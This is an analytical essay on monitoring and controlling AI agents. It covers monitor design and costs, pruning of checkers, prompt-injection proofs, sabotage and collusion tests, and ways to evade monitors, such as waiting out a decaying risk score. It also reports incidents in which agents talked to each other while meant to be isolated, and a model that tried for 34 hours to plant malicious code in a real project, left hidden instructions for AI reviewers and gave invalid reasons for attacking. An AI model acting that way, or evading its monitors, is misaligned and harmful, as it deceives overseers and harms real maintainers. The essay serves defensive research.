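Watcher first applies fixed rules, which settle 55% of actions in Apollo's own traffic. By default, for example, they approve any action that only reads data. A small, fast model, GPT-5.6 Luna, checks the rest and passes anything doubtful, about 6% of all actions, to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, for a final decision. On average, Watcher blocks fewer than one action in 1,000, either stopping it outright or referring it to the user, depending on the settings.

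Both models score each action from 1 (harmless) to 10 (catastrophic), and by default Watcher blocks an action that the strong model scores at 6 or above. The score reflects the harm Apollo expects if the action is allowed, which may be greater than the immediate harm. For example, when an agent hijacked by hidden instructions asks to read a file of passwords, nothing has leaked yet, but the next step probably will leak them. A command to kill every process would likewise count as dangerous even if it timed out.

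The first layer may weaken this protection. Reading a password file is a read-only action, so the default rules could approve it before either model checks it, unless another rule makes an exception.

Unlike OpenAI, Apollo publishes error rates. It took real coding sessions and inserted failures of chosen severity, which gave 1,965 actions from 900 sessions.

| Measure | Default version | Cheaper version |
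|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, severity 8–10 | 92.9% | 88.4% |
| False-alarm rate, severity 1–3 | 0% | Under 1% |
| Added cost | 3–5% | 1–3% |
| Added delay | 6–8% | 8–12% |

The default version also flagged every case of severity 9 or 10. These are good results, but Apollo chose the models, instructions and thresholds by how well they did on its own evaluations, so the figures probably overstate the product's performance. Language models produced most of the labels, and Apollo compared their judgements with just over 100 actions that a researcher had labelled by hand. The headline rates also leave out severities 4 to 7, which include the blocking threshold and presumably the hardest decisions.

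The block rate of less than one in 1,000 comes from daily use, but it doesn't reveal how many dangerous actions got through.

Apollo found that showing the monitor more of the trajectory almost always improved its judgement. Zhang and colleagues found that critics of finished code benefited much less from this. The difference makes sense because a critic can test the code itself, while a monitor often has to work out whether the user wanted the action. To reduce cost and delay, Apollo leaves out tool results, which make up most of the text, and accepts slightly worse judgement.

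The user is the last layer of review, and the design depends on sending them very few alerts. According to Apollo Research's *Watcher*, a technical guide for teams, checking most safe actions takes under two seconds, and only a small fraction of the actions that reach the strong model need a person's review. That should reduce approval fatigue. But a person who sees one alert per thousand actions may know little about what the agent was doing, so the alert has to include enough context for them to make a decision. The staff who responded on June 27 correctly identified the source of the activity but misjudged what it meant.

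### Network logs or AI monitors?

The programmer Simon Willison favours network logs over AI monitors. A network log records which machines connected to which, and nothing an agent writes about its intentions changes that record. A simple program can raise an alarm when a machine that should be offline contacts the internet.

The Hugging Face incident somewhat supports this view. The alerts of June 27 and July 19 came from a security tool that had detected a network scan and odd account activity. Plain text search also helped afterwards. The first transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received covered only about 30% of the relevant agent activity. A search for the message board's address and the prefix that agents put on their messages then found the agents behind well over 95% of the board's messages.

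That search worked because the investigators already knew what to search for. Before the attack, the agents' traffic went through Artifactory, a service they had permission to use, and a log of permitted connections doesn't show what the connections were for. Logs are also less reliable if agents can alter them. By July 19, agents had administrator access to systems running the message board, and OpenAI didn't copy the board's contents until July 20. The investigators think it unlikely that agents had altered the record in any important way, but they can't rule it out.

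The usual reply to Willison is that no human team could read logs at this volume, which is plainly true of the transcripts. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged three million tokens, they would contain nearly three billion words, which would take one person almost a hundred years to read full time. Wijk and colleagues say that without AI, their investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available.

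The reply is weaker for the messages, because ten people could have read all 63,000 in about a week, at 20 seconds each (350 hours in total). Many messages made little sense without the transcripts behind them, but a reader could have seen that agents meant to be isolated were talking to one another without understanding every message. Nobody has to read most network logs, since fixed rules can search them for forbidden connections. A rule could have cut off the agents' access as soon as a forbidden connection appeared, leaving the AI monitor to work out what they had been trying to do.

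## What happens when checkers are removed to save money?

Investigating the Hugging Face incident cost roughly $300 in computing per transcript. Routine checks cost far less, but a company pays for them on every run, including those in which nothing goes wrong. Removing a checker saves a known sum, but the failures that the checker would have prevented are harder to see.

### What a checker costs

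Checkers often add little to computing costs. A separate critic added 0–25% to the cost of the coding agents described earlier, and Apollo's Watcher adds 3–5% to cost and 6–8% to running time. Monitoring also has costs outside the computing budget. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) use the example of a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and check their credit histories. They argue that recording every model call, reasoning step and tool use would make the logs impractically expensive to store and process, and that the records are scattered among companies that don't share them.

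Disk space is unlikely to be the main obstacle. At three million tokens each and roughly four bytes per token, the 1,300 Hugging Face transcripts would take up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Processing the text costs much more than storing it, and the bank must also control who can read clients' data in the logs and for how long.

Human review can cost more than the checker itself. Suppose a reviewer costs $60 an hour and needs 15 minutes per alert. Review then adds 1.5 cents to the average run if one run in 1,000 raises an alert, and 30 cents if one in 50 does. Reviewers also tire. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a 71% burnout rate among staff in security operations centres, who face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false.

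### Is the 20% overhead still right?

Srikumar and Nguyen also repeat the widely quoted figure that Anthropic's constitutional classifiers can add more than 20% to the cost of running a model. These classifiers monitor conversations for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The figure is out of date. It matches the version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which added 23.7%, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation of classifiers. Multiplying the two percentages gives an overhead of about 0.8%. This estimate is rough because the old and new systems guard different models, but it agrees with the "about 1%" that Srikumar and Nguyen give later in their article.

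The saving came from checking in stages. An intermediate version had a small model read every conversation and pass about 10% of them to a larger one. The small model cost about a third as much per conversation as the larger one, but because it read everything, it accounted for 77% of the system's cost. The current version replaces the small model with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model already computes while writing its answer. The probe costs almost nothing and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. A company that rents a model usually can't see those numbers, so it would have to use a small model or fixed rules for the first stage.

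The cheaper system does not seem weaker. People paid to attack the classifiers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the previous generation, and found one in about 198,000 queries to the current version. At the old rate, they would have found an average of between three and four in 198,000 queries, and would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the new system is no worse, and weaker evidence that it is better.

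The new system also refuses fewer requests, 0.05% compared with 0.073% for the previous generation, according to Cunningham and colleagues' own table. They compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, which makes the improvement look larger.

### How pruning methods decide what to drop

Anthropic kept its monitor and made it cheaper, but researchers working on the cost of multi-agent systems more often look for agents or messages that a system can do without. *Cut the Crap* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) introduced AgentPrune, which cuts messages. It gives each route between two agents a trainable weight, then runs the team many times with different routes open, using as few as five or ten training questions. It raises the weights of routes that were open when the team scored well, and the training also favours simple patterns of connection. It then closes the routes with the lowest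 weights. A critic could therefore keep running, and costing money, even though its objections no longer reach any other agent.

AgentPrune reduced input tokens by 28% to 73% in two existing systems, with little change in accuracy. On one set of mathematics questions, though, the reduction calculated from the published token counts was only 12%.

*AgentDropout* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also removes whole agents. It trains similar weights on 40 examples, then drops the agents with the weakest connections in each round of discussion. It used 21.6% fewer input tokens than AgentPrune and scored 1.14 points higher on average.

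Neither method treats a checker differently from any other agent. In AgentDropout's worked example, a physics question about the light atoms emit, the method removes a historian from the first round and a "knowledgeable expert" from the second, but keeps the critic in both. The critic had contributed by objecting that the expert had listed search terms instead of analysing the problem. But one question can't show how often critics are kept, and a critic whose objections rarely matter in training would be an obvious candidate for removal.

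### Were the dropped agents doing anything?

With the Llama 3 model, AgentDropout was tested on tasks where the full team added almost nothing, so removing most of the team was bound to look harmless. The full team averaged 65.7%, and a single agent told to reason step by step averaged 65.6%. When AgentDropout removed agents and routes at a rate of 80%, the team still scored 66.0%, with less than a fifth of the input tokens.

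In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five pruning methods with the same models, agents and software, on four sets of tasks and five starting networks. For each pruned team, they built a control by deleting the same amount of structure at random. Learned pruning lowered accuracy by 0.77 points on average, and random pruning lowered it by 0.44.

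Much of the first average comes from one method, GPTSwarm, which lost 86 points on arithmetic problems after it cut a few links that a chain of agents depended on. Without GPTSwarm, learned pruning gained about 0.2 points and random pruning lost about 0.5. Nearly all of this advantage over random pruning came from two other methods, while AgentPrune and AgentDropout did about as well as their random controls.

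The savings were unreliable too. AgentPrune adds an agent that collects the other agents' outputs and makes the final decision, which raised input tokens by 24% on one network. Another method, AGP, cut a coding team's input tokens by 98% but lowered its accuracy from 87% to 70%, below the 83% of a single agent. All the models had 4 to 8 billion parameters, so these effects may be larger or smaller in frontier models.

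For checkers, the most important finding is that some of the savings came from disabling agents that run code or look up facts. In programming and mathematics, those are often the agents that can test an answer, so disabling them can remove the system's best source of outside evidence. *Roles with Rails* (2026) describes a method that scores each agent's contribution and uses the scores to assign work. As a simple protection, it keeps validators and the last agent with a required ability, even if they score low.

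### Pruning and faulty agents

Pruning might also help against faulty agents by cutting off bad messages. In AgentPrune's own test on general-knowledge questions, sabotaging an agent's profile reduced a fully connected team's accuracy from 83.1% to 78.4%. With pruning, the sabotaged team scored 83.9%, likely because the faulty agent's messages lowered the score during training, so that agent's routes lost weight.

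That explanation would apply only to an agent that is already faulty when the team is pruned. If an agent fails later, the pruned team has fewer links through which another agent could correct it, and *ResMAS* found that teams with more links withstand random failures better. *M³Prune* (2026), a pruning method for teams that handle text and images, includes a critic among its agents, and its attack test replaces a randomly chosen agent with an attacker. That agent could be the critic, a case that most experiments with planted faults leave out.

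### Taking parts out of a harness

*SHARP* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to harnesses. It switches off one module at a time, such as a tool or a block of instructions, and measures the change in task score and tokens. It protects modules whose removal clearly lowers the score and removes the rest to save tokens, starting with those that help least.

On GAIA's research tasks, the success rate of OpenHands, an open-source agent harness, rose from 29.4% to 35.0% after 24 of its 27 modules were removed, then fell to 14.4% when the last three were removed. The increase was from 53 to 63 successes in 180 runs, which could easily be due to chance, especially since this was the best of several pruned versions. The result is stronger evidence that most modules were unnecessary for these tasks than that removing them helped.

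The 27 candidates included security guidance and an instruction to assess the risk of each action. Only three modules were left, so at least one of these two had probably been removed. Both are instructions to the worker rather than separate checkers, but they address risks that a task score doesn't measure. GAIA grades only the final answer, so an agent that ran a reckless command would still get full credit if it answered correctly.

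Testing one part at a time can also hide the value of overlapping checks. If two critics catch the same errors, removing either one alone changes nothing, and a developer might conclude that neither is needed. Gao and colleagues reduce this risk by testing the pruned combinations on new tasks, but they again measure only task score and tokens.

Individual checking roles have made small but real contributions where they have been measured. Leni's recalculation check accounted for 1.5 points of success on spreadsheet tasks. In Barrak's chains of three agents, the final critic added about three points on exam questions. Because that critic acts last, subtracting its changes is nearly as good a test as running the chain without it, provided that the executor would have given the same answers if no critic followed.

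### Does an unchecked worker behave differently?

That proviso matters because removing a checker loses its fixes and can also change how the worker behaves. Suppose a worker makes a mistake in 10% of tasks and a critic gets 60% of those mistakes fixed, so 4% of tasks fail. Without the critic, 10% fail if the worker behaves as before. If the worker also tests its code less carefully, 15% might fail. If it is instead told that nobody else will check its work, it may test more, and only 7% might fail.

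A language model can respond to a checker only through its training or what it reads during the task. So removing a silent monitor that the worker's instructions never mention can't change how the worker behaves in that run. Removing the shop's critic would change the coder's behavior considerably, because the two agree on acceptance criteria before the coder starts, and those criteria would be lost too. A monitor that blocks commands also affects the worker, because its refusals stay in the trajectory and influence what the worker tries next.

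The SHARP run records show that removing one part of a harness can greatly change a worker's behaviour, for better or worse. A shopping agent instructed to look for cheaper alternatives found the right five products, then made 26 more searches and looked up 26 more product pages without changing its choice. Without those instructions, it chose the same products with 14 model calls instead of 43. But when Gao and colleagues removed the tool that a literature-search agent used to submit its answer, the agent kept searching and answering until it ran out of steps. Neither part was a checker, so these cases show only that removing part of a harness can have a large effect.

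The bluff in the coding experiments, a false report of failure, is more relevant. It shows that a claimed verdict can change behavior even when no real check was done, but not whether workers take more care when they merely expect a check.

An experiment could separate the two effects by telling only some workers to expect a critic, then giving the critic's findings to half of each group. Among workers who received no findings, any difference between the two groups would have to come from their expectations. None of the pruning or harness experiments above makes this comparison, so they don't show how much of the loss from removing a checker comes from workers behaving differently.

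### When does a checker pay for itself?

Whatever the cause, a developer can compare the total loss with the saving. Let *k* be the checker's cost per run, including retries and human review, *g* the net increase in the share of runs that succeed, and *L* the cost of one failure. The checker pays for itself when

g · L > k, or L > k/g.

A check that costs $0.20 and raises the success rate by six percentage points is worth having if a failure costs more than $0.20/0.06, or about $3.33. If it added only 1.5 points, as the Leni check did, the threshold would be about $13.

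The rule is most useful for deciding how much checking to buy. In the coding experiments, going from one round of review to two cost an extra $0.14 per run and raised the success rate by 2.9 percentage points, or about $4.80 per additional success. Going from two rounds to four cost another $0.16 per run and added only half a point, or $32 per additional success. A company that loses $10 on each failure should pay for the second round but not the third and fourth.

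The threshold also changes as models improve. If a better worker makes so few errors that the $0.20 check adds only one percentage point, a failure has to cost more than $20 to justify the check, so removing the checker can be the right decision. This is a good reason to measure *g* again after every change of model. The pattern resembles the diminishing returns that Kim and colleagues found for coordination between agents.

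### Why removal can look free in testing

The calculation is much harder for a monitor that guards against rare events. Suppose an agent does something disastrous, such as emptying the live orders table, once in 1,000 runs. The chance that a test of 300 runs contains no such event is

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74.

Three out of four tests would therefore show the monitor's cost, delays and false alarms but no benefit, so the system would look better without it.

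A test of 300 runs with no disasters is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a disaster rate of up to about 1%. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one disaster, and one is far too few to estimate what share the monitor catches. Pruning methods use far fewer examples. AgentDropout's training set of 40 would have a 96% chance of containing no disasters, in which case training would provide no evidence for keeping the monitor.

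Yet the monitor may be well worth its price. If it stops 90% of these events, it prevents 0.9 disasters in every 1,000 runs. At $0.20 per run, it pays for itself if a disaster costs more than about $222, and losing the record of every open order would cost most shops more than that. The developer can't get these numbers from an ordinary test, but can estimate the catch rate by planting faults and the frequency of the event from records of many real runs.

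### Cheaper ways to keep checking

Instead of checking every run or none, a developer can check a random sample, use a cheap screen to select runs for a full check, or check only irreversible actions. The table uses invented figures to compare these choices for 10,000 runs a month. Fully checking every run costs $0.20 per run, saves 600 runs from ordinary errors and stops nine of ten disasters.

| Choice | Monthly cost | Ordinary errors fixed | Disasters stopped, of 10 |
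|---|---|---|---|
| Full check of every run | $2,000 | 600 | 9 |
| Full check of a random tenth | $200 | 60 | 0.9 |
| Screen at $0.01, full check of the 20% it selects | $500 | 540 | 8.1 |
| Check at $0.05, only in the fifth of runs with an irreversible action | $100 | 0 | Up to 9 |
| No check | $0 | 0 | 0 |

Checking only a random sample of runs reduces cost and protection in the same proportion, so each error caught costs as much as before. Sampling is mainly useful for measurement. Checking 60 runs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one example of a fault that affects 5% of runs, and the developer can then fix the cause. Srikumar and Nguyen point to network security, where operators log perhaps one data packet in 1,000. However, sampling can't prevent a disaster if nobody reads the sample until the next day.

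The screen does much better in this example because it selects 90% of the errors that the full check would have fixed. Checking everything in full would cost $1,500 more, fix another 60 errors at $25 each, and stop roughly one more disaster. The screen's weakness is that errors it misses never reach the better checker. Screening saves the most money when faults are rare. Anthropic's probe can forward only 5.5% of traffic because few conversations concern weapons. By contrast, the coding agents failed 45% of their Terminal-Bench runs, so a screen that selected all of those would save little.

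Checking only irreversible actions is the cheapest way to protect against disasters, provided the harness can recognise those actions. This is easy when payments and deletions have their own tools, but hard when the agent can type any command. The approach does not protect against ordinary mistakes. The voucher error would go unchecked while the coder was writing the page, and the wrong refunds might later pass the check if each one looked like a normal payment.

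Srikumar and Nguyen recommend matching the amount of monitoring to the risk of each deployment, so that an agent checking loan applications gets far more than one summarising meetings. They observe that the amount currently depends on engineering budgets instead. The same reasoning supports using different checks for different steps within one deployment. The shop could keep a veto on every command that touches live orders, run the critic once before each release, and have a person compare a few dozen refunds a month with the payment records.

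## Do monitors widen the attack surface, and is a system safer without them?

Cost is one reason to remove a monitor, and security may be another. A monitor often reads outsiders' text and holds permissions, either of which adds to a system's attack surface, the set of points at which an attacker could influence the system.

### The case for removal

A monitor has to read what the worker reads or writes, which can expose it to prompt injection. If the monitor shares the worker's weaknesses, text that misled the worker may also mislead the monitor.

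A monitor may also be a more valuable target than any single worker agent. It may need to read every agent's messages, including customers' private data, to judge conduct across the whole system. Some designs also let it rewrite those messages or use its own tools. An attacker who can't get a harmful action past the monitor can still trigger false alarms until legitimate work stops.

Monitors also change how people use agents. Claude Code's monitor took over approvals that users previously handled. If an attacker fools it, the user may be worse off than someone who has no monitor and reads each command.

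### What can an attacker gain through a monitor?

These objections are more or less serious depending on what the monitor is allowed to do. Let *p* be the chance that an attack leads the worker to attempt a harmful action, and *q* the chance that the monitor lets the action through. The chance of harm is *p* without a monitor and *p·q* with one that can only block actions. Even if the attacker controls the monitor completely (*q* = 1), harmful actions are no more likely than without it.

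A monitor that can edit messages or call tools adds a second route. A corrupted editor could insert false instructions into messages that other agents trust, and a corrupted monitor with tools could do the damage itself. If *r* is the chance of harm by this route, the total is at most *p·q* + *r*, so the monitor still reduces the risk whenever

r < p(1 − q).

With *p* = 10% and *q* = 20%, for example, *r* must stay below 8%. Climbing the ladder of authority tends to raise *r*.

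The formula assumes that *p* stays the same when the developer adds a monitor. If the developer then gives the worker more freedom, *p* rises and the benefit shrinks. The formula also leaves out harm from refusals, such as when the monitor blocks a command that would cancel a stolen password.

### A proof about agents and monitors

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, analyzes the deny-only case mathematically. In the model, a trusted planner fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything an outsider wrote. A monitor then allows or denies every tool call and every request to read outside text. The attacker can't influence the monitor's rules, and the monitor has no access to an email's contents when it decides whether the agent may open it.

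Suppose the shop's assistant looks up a customer's address, then opens an email and summarises it for the owner. Hidden instructions in the email tell the assistant to send the address to an outside website. If the assistant has a tool for fetching web pages, it may follow them. Dongol's remedy is a fence, a rule that withdraws the tool when the assistant opens the email. The model can still request the web page, but the monitor blocks the request.

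Dongol defines security by comparing the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor but never obeys outside text. Take two possible values of the private data, σ₁ and σ₂. They leak if an attacker who sends the same content in both cases can observe a difference. The agent is relatively secure if, for every such pair,

σ₁ and σ₂ leak from the agent ⟹ σ₁ and σ₂ leak from the reference agent.

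The attacker may need to send the reference agent a different message to see the difference. Dongol describes an assistant that sends its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. If hidden instructions make the assistant send the calendar, it still counts as secure, because a genuine request would have revealed the same thing. It no longer counts as secure if the instructions make it add a password-reset code that the plan never sends.

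The composition theorem splits the proof into one property of the agent and one of the monitor. The agent must depart from its plan only by making requests of a known kind, and only after reading outside text. Once the agent first reads such text, the monitor must silently refuse every request of that kind. If both properties hold, the injected requests change nothing the attacker can see. A designer can prove the monitor's property once and reuse the proof with any plan. Isabelle, a proof checker, verified the theorems and the verdicts on 25 small example agents.

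### What the proof leaves open

The theorem compares an agent with its reference under the same monitor, so it doesn't show how a system with a monitor differs from one without. A pair of examples comes closer to that comparison, since the summarising agent leaks private data without the fence and is secure with it.

The theorem also assumes that the attacker can't corrupt the monitor, which matters more to the argument for removing monitors. Monitors that apply fixed rules can meet this condition, but language-model monitors can't.

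The proof also covers only leaks. It doesn't cover instructions that make the agent empty the orders table, because those would reveal nothing to the attacker. It also doesn't cover multi-agent systems or agents that choose every step as they go, as coding agents commonly do. The fence theorem assumes that each injection produces a single call and that when the model obeys doesn't depend on secrets or on the monitor's answers. A monitor that refuses everything would also pass the test, so the developer has to check separately that the agent can still do its job.

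Some of Dongol's examples show that even a deny-only monitor can itself leak a little information. If a refusal depends on a private setting and the attacker can see the refusal, perhaps in an error message, the attacker learns something about the setting. The timing of an approved message can leak information in the same way. The risk *r* for such a monitor is therefore small but not always zero.

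### Attacks with and without a monitor

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of several defences. In its main coding test, teams of GPT-5.4 agents fixed several bugs in a shared project. In some runs one agent had instructions to sabotage the code, and in others two agents colluded.

The monitor was GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model. It received one message or tool call at a time, rated its suspiciousness from 0 to 1, and blocked anything rated 0.5 or higher. A second version, the guardian, also received the agent's history. In the "dual-LLM" defence, a model with no tools replaces everything the worker's tools return with a summary. Each attack figure comes from 50 runs.

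| Defence | One hostile agent succeeds | Colluding agents succeed | Bugs fixed when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% | 55.5% |
| Warning in the worker's instructions | 64% | 40% | 62.5% |
| Monitor | 12% | 30% | 52.0% |
| Guardian | 12% | 34% | 57.5% |
| Dual-LLM | 48% | 24% | 46.5% |

Removing the monitor would raise a single hostile agent's success rate from 12% to 72%. The monitor made no measurable difference against collusion, probably because each agent's actions looked harmless on their own.

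Under the formula, an attacker would have to cause harm through the monitor itself in about 60% of runs to cancel its benefit against a hostile agent. That seems unlikely for a monitor that can only block. But the attacks followed fixed scripts and did not adapt to the defences, which Hagag and colleagues say probably makes the defences look better than they are. The results measure a monitor's benefit against attackers who ignore it, so they don't test the case for removing monitors, which concerns attackers who take the monitor into account.

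The monitor reduced useful work only slightly, from 55.5% to 52.0%, and the drop could easily be due to chance. It wrongly blocked something in 14 of the 50 ordinary tasks, but the agents found another way. Raising the blocking threshold to 0.9 cut false blocks from 27 to 3 but let the hostile agent succeed in 30% of runs. The higher threshold still kept 42 of the 60 percentage points of security gain, although Hagag and colleagues describe it as losing most of that gain.

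The dual-LLM defence, which rewrites text, was the only one that clearly reduced performance on ordinary work. The drop was about nine points, because its summaries left out details the workers needed, and it occurred without any attack on the rewriting model. The defence also gave weaker protection, but that comparison is less fair because it is designed to filter hostile text from outside, and here the hostile instructions were in the agent's own prompt.

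The monitor also helped when users themselves asked for harmful actions. When Qwen3-235B controlled a web browser, the monitor cut the success rate of these requests from 36% to 10%, while completion of ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 85% (from 49 tasks to 44). When GPT-4o wrote code, the monitor cut the success rate of malware requests from 11% to zero, while the number of ordinary tasks completed fell from 24 to 22 out of 50. Both drops in ordinary tasks are small enough to be due to chance.

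### What were the five modules?

In *Safety Does Not Compose*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested LoopHarness, a system that guards an agent working unattended through many rounds. Removing any one of its five modules raised attack success by 96 to 97.5 percentage points. This seems to be far stronger evidence against removing monitors, but most of the modules are not monitors in the sense of a model that watches conduct.

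| Module | What it does | Rise in the attack aimed at it | Rise across all five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake and provenance monitor | Applies rules about scope, source and authorisation to new work | 97.5 points | 19.5 points |
| Memory-integrity guard | Detects tampering with stored memory and limits what the agent can recall | 96.0 | 19.2 |
| Stopping arbiter | Accepts or rejects each round's outcome, using rules and at most one call to a checking model | 97.5 | 19.5 |
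| Risk cumulant | Carries a risk score from one round to the next | 97.0 | 19.4 |
| Governor | Limits risky actions and stops the run when they exceed a budget | 96.5 | 38.7 |

Only the arbiter includes a language-model checker. The intake monitor, despite its name, is a set of admission rules, and the other three consist of logs, counters and limits.

The researchers also designed each attack to break the rule that one module enforces, so a large rise was to be expected when that module was missing. The last column better shows how much one removal weakens the whole system, though it also depends on the choice of attacks.

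Removing the arbiter removed both its rules and its checking model, so that test can't isolate the model's contribution. In another test, Wu and colleagues kept the arbiter but replaced its independent checking model with the worker's model. Attacks still succeeded only 0.1% of the time, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 96.9% to 92.9%, mainly because the arbiter stopped sound runs. These results support rule enforcement much more than they support a language-model monitor.

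These attacks succeeded in 97.6% of 1,000 runs without any safeguards and in 0.1% with the complete LoopHarness system, while completion of ordinary tasks fell by only half a point. With a conventional set of safeguards, which included a model that judged tool calls, the attacks still succeeded in 97.6% of runs. Four of the five attacks could be recognised only by combining records from different rounds, and the conventional safeguards started afresh each round.

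### An alarm that nobody can clear

The same study contains the best evidence for removal. LoopHarness calculates its risk score after round *i* as

Ξᵢ = max(rᵢ, γ · Ξᵢ₋₁),

where rᵢ is the risk observed in that round and γ is the share of the earlier score that carries over. With γ = 0.7, an incident scored at 0.8 counts as 0.56 after one quiet round and 0.39 after two. If the system blocks sensitive work at 0.5 or above, an attacker only has to wait for two rounds. In the experiment, waiting that long raised attack success from 0% to 97%.

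LoopHarness prevents this by permanently setting γ to 1 once somebody breaks one of its structural rules. The score then stays at 0.8 however long the attacker waits.

That permanence lets an attacker block the agent's work by triggering the lock. When attackers tried only to do this, LoopHarness finished all its work in no run, while the same agent without safeguards did so in every run. LoopHarness also recorded no halt that would have called in the operator, so the blocked work could have gone unnoticed.

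Wu and colleagues propose letting an authorised person clear the lock for a specific purpose, but have not tested this. Claude Code already has a related fallback, which asks the user for approval after repeated blocks. False blocks in the ORBIT coding test did little damage because each affected only one action and the agent could try another. A provoked alarm does much more harm when it applies to the whole system and never expires.

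### The UK tests with classifiers switched off

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a hacking exercise to measure AI models' raw abilities. The exercise was run with the AI companies' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests, turned off. Shivam (2026), in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*, reports that AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and gave the agents live internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet.

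These figures do not measure the effect of removing a monitor. It is unclear whether matched runs with the classifiers on exist, and without such runs there is no rate to compare with 10 in 122. Even a matched comparison could mislead, because classifiers that block hacking might stop an agent early in a hacking exercise. That would reduce unsanctioned actions without showing that the classifiers can tell a permitted target from a forbidden one.

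The behaviour was also less widespread than the number 19 suggests. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), AISI warned against treating the actions as independent breaches, because one agent took most of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the behaviour in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%.

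AISI also kept some monitoring in place. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that security monitoring detected a connection through Tor, a network that hides users' locations. AISI ended the runs within about an hour of the alert and is adding real-time monitoring to future tests.

In the most serious case, an agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It also left hidden instructions for AI tools that might review the code. A bystander warned that the code was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it. Attacks on checkers are therefore no longer hypothetical, and nobody had told this agent to attempt one.

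In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation. They found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were part of the exercise. It frequently attacked even in situations where it would say, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. The researchers warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder, since a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning might accept them. Checking targets against a list of the exercise's addresses would avoid this weakness.

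### Narrowing a monitor instead of removing it

A developer can often reduce what an attacker gains from a monitor without losing the monitor's protection. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews defences for agents and suggests that separating privileges and dividing up memory may last longer than generic prompt filtering alone. This is a judgement from a review rather than an experimental result, but it fits the evidence above.

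| Change | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | A corrupted monitor changing data or using tools | Wrong verdicts, and exposure of whatever private data it reads |
| Fixed-form verdicts | Hidden instructions passing through the monitor to other agents | Small leaks through the verdicts themselves |
| Isolation | Old text influencing new checks, and stolen data leaving through the monitor | Hostile text in the item under review |
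| Deterministic rules | An attacker talking the checker into approval | Harmful actions that the rules permit |

A monitor with read-only access should also be isolated from the internet, because one that can read customers' addresses and contact outside websites could still leak them. Starting each check in a new session also helps. In one of Dongol's examples, data leaks because the system restores a tool while an earlier hostile email is still in the model's context, which a new session prevents. Hiding tool results from the monitor would reduce its exposure further but make its judgement slightly worse, as with Apollo Research's Watcher.

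A fixed-form verdict might be "allow", "hold" or "deny". Such a verdict carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, which is too little to contain an instruction, while a written explanation can easily contain one. The fixed form also avoids the hedged warnings that defeated enforcement in Wang's test of Grok-4. It suits monitors better than critics, because critics' explanations help workers make repairs.

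Deterministic rules can limit the damage even if an attacker controls the language-model checker. Wu and colleagues prove that the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions under LoopHarness is at most

B + m − 1 + m/δ.

Here *B* is the budget for actions that the rules recognise as risky, *m* is the maximum number of irreversible actions in one round, and δ is the minimum chance that the arbiter catches a round containing an unauthorised action that the rules permit. With *B* = 3, *m* = 2 and δ = 0.5, the limit is 4 + 4 = 8. If an attacker corrupts the checker, δ may fall towards zero, which makes the second part grow without bound. The first part stays at 4 because no model helps enforce it. The proof assumes that every irreversible action goes through the gate and that nobody can reset the budget's counter.

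In the shop, a fixed rule would protect the live orders. The language-model monitor would have no tools, passwords or internet access, and would judge only the less clear-cut commands. An attacker who fooled this monitor could get a bad command approved or a good one refused, but couldn't use it to reach the orders directly.

None of these studies compares a narrowed monitor, a privileged one and no monitor under attacks aimed at the monitor. Until one does, the case for removing a monitor is strongest where it has powers the developer can't take away, or where a fixed rule already stops everything the monitor was meant to catch.
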